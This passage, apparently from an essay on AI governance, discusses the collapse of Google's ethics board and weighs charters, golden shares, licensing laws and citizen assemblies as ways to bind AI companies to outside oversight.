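Companies can end most of the outside oversight they have set up. In an interview quoted by Masley, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman describes Google's attempt to create an ethics board. Its nine members could not block a technology and would have seen only what the company showed them. Critics objected to one member, the conservative president of the Heritage Foundation, over her remarks about gay and transgender people. Several members left, and the board collapsed within a week. According to Suleyman, the episode made Google's parent company lose interest in giving DeepMind a more independent structure.

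The board failed partly because some people would not share power with a conservative, as any representative assembly would require. It also had no basis in law or contract, so Google could drop it as soon as it became inconvenient. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found many proposals for regulation but no clear rules.

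A company could bind itself by writing an assembly's powers into its charter or by giving an independent trustee a golden share. The stag hunt suggests that it might do so willingly when its rivals accept the same limits and it values the shared slowdown. It has much less reason to accept limits on a decision it expects to lose. A legislature could impose those limits on every company, for example by making a licence to train frontier models depend on meeting safety standards set by an assembly. Courts could then enforce the licence.

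Passing such a law would usually require organised pressure, since the companies would lose power and could afford to fight it. Landemore appeals to the chief executives by name and asks governments to promise action on the results, but she offers no way to compel either. One Project says two thirds of Americans support citizen panels to help set AI rules, but admits nobody has yet turned this support into a political demand. In Ireland, campaigners had fought over abortion and gay rights for decades before the government convened its assemblies, so the Irish example does not show that organisation is unnecessary.

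The pressure does not always require a cross-party coalition. A party that controls a state government can pass a law on its own, and a bailout could give federal officials leverage over a company without any popular movement. A bill in Congress would face the same Senate rules and possible presidential veto as any other AI bill.

A coalition could also make an assembly its main demand. Unions, churches and safety campaigners who disagree about a pause might agree to let an assembly decide, but they would all have to accept its decision. Accepting it would be hardest for people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, because the assembly might vote to let a company build it.
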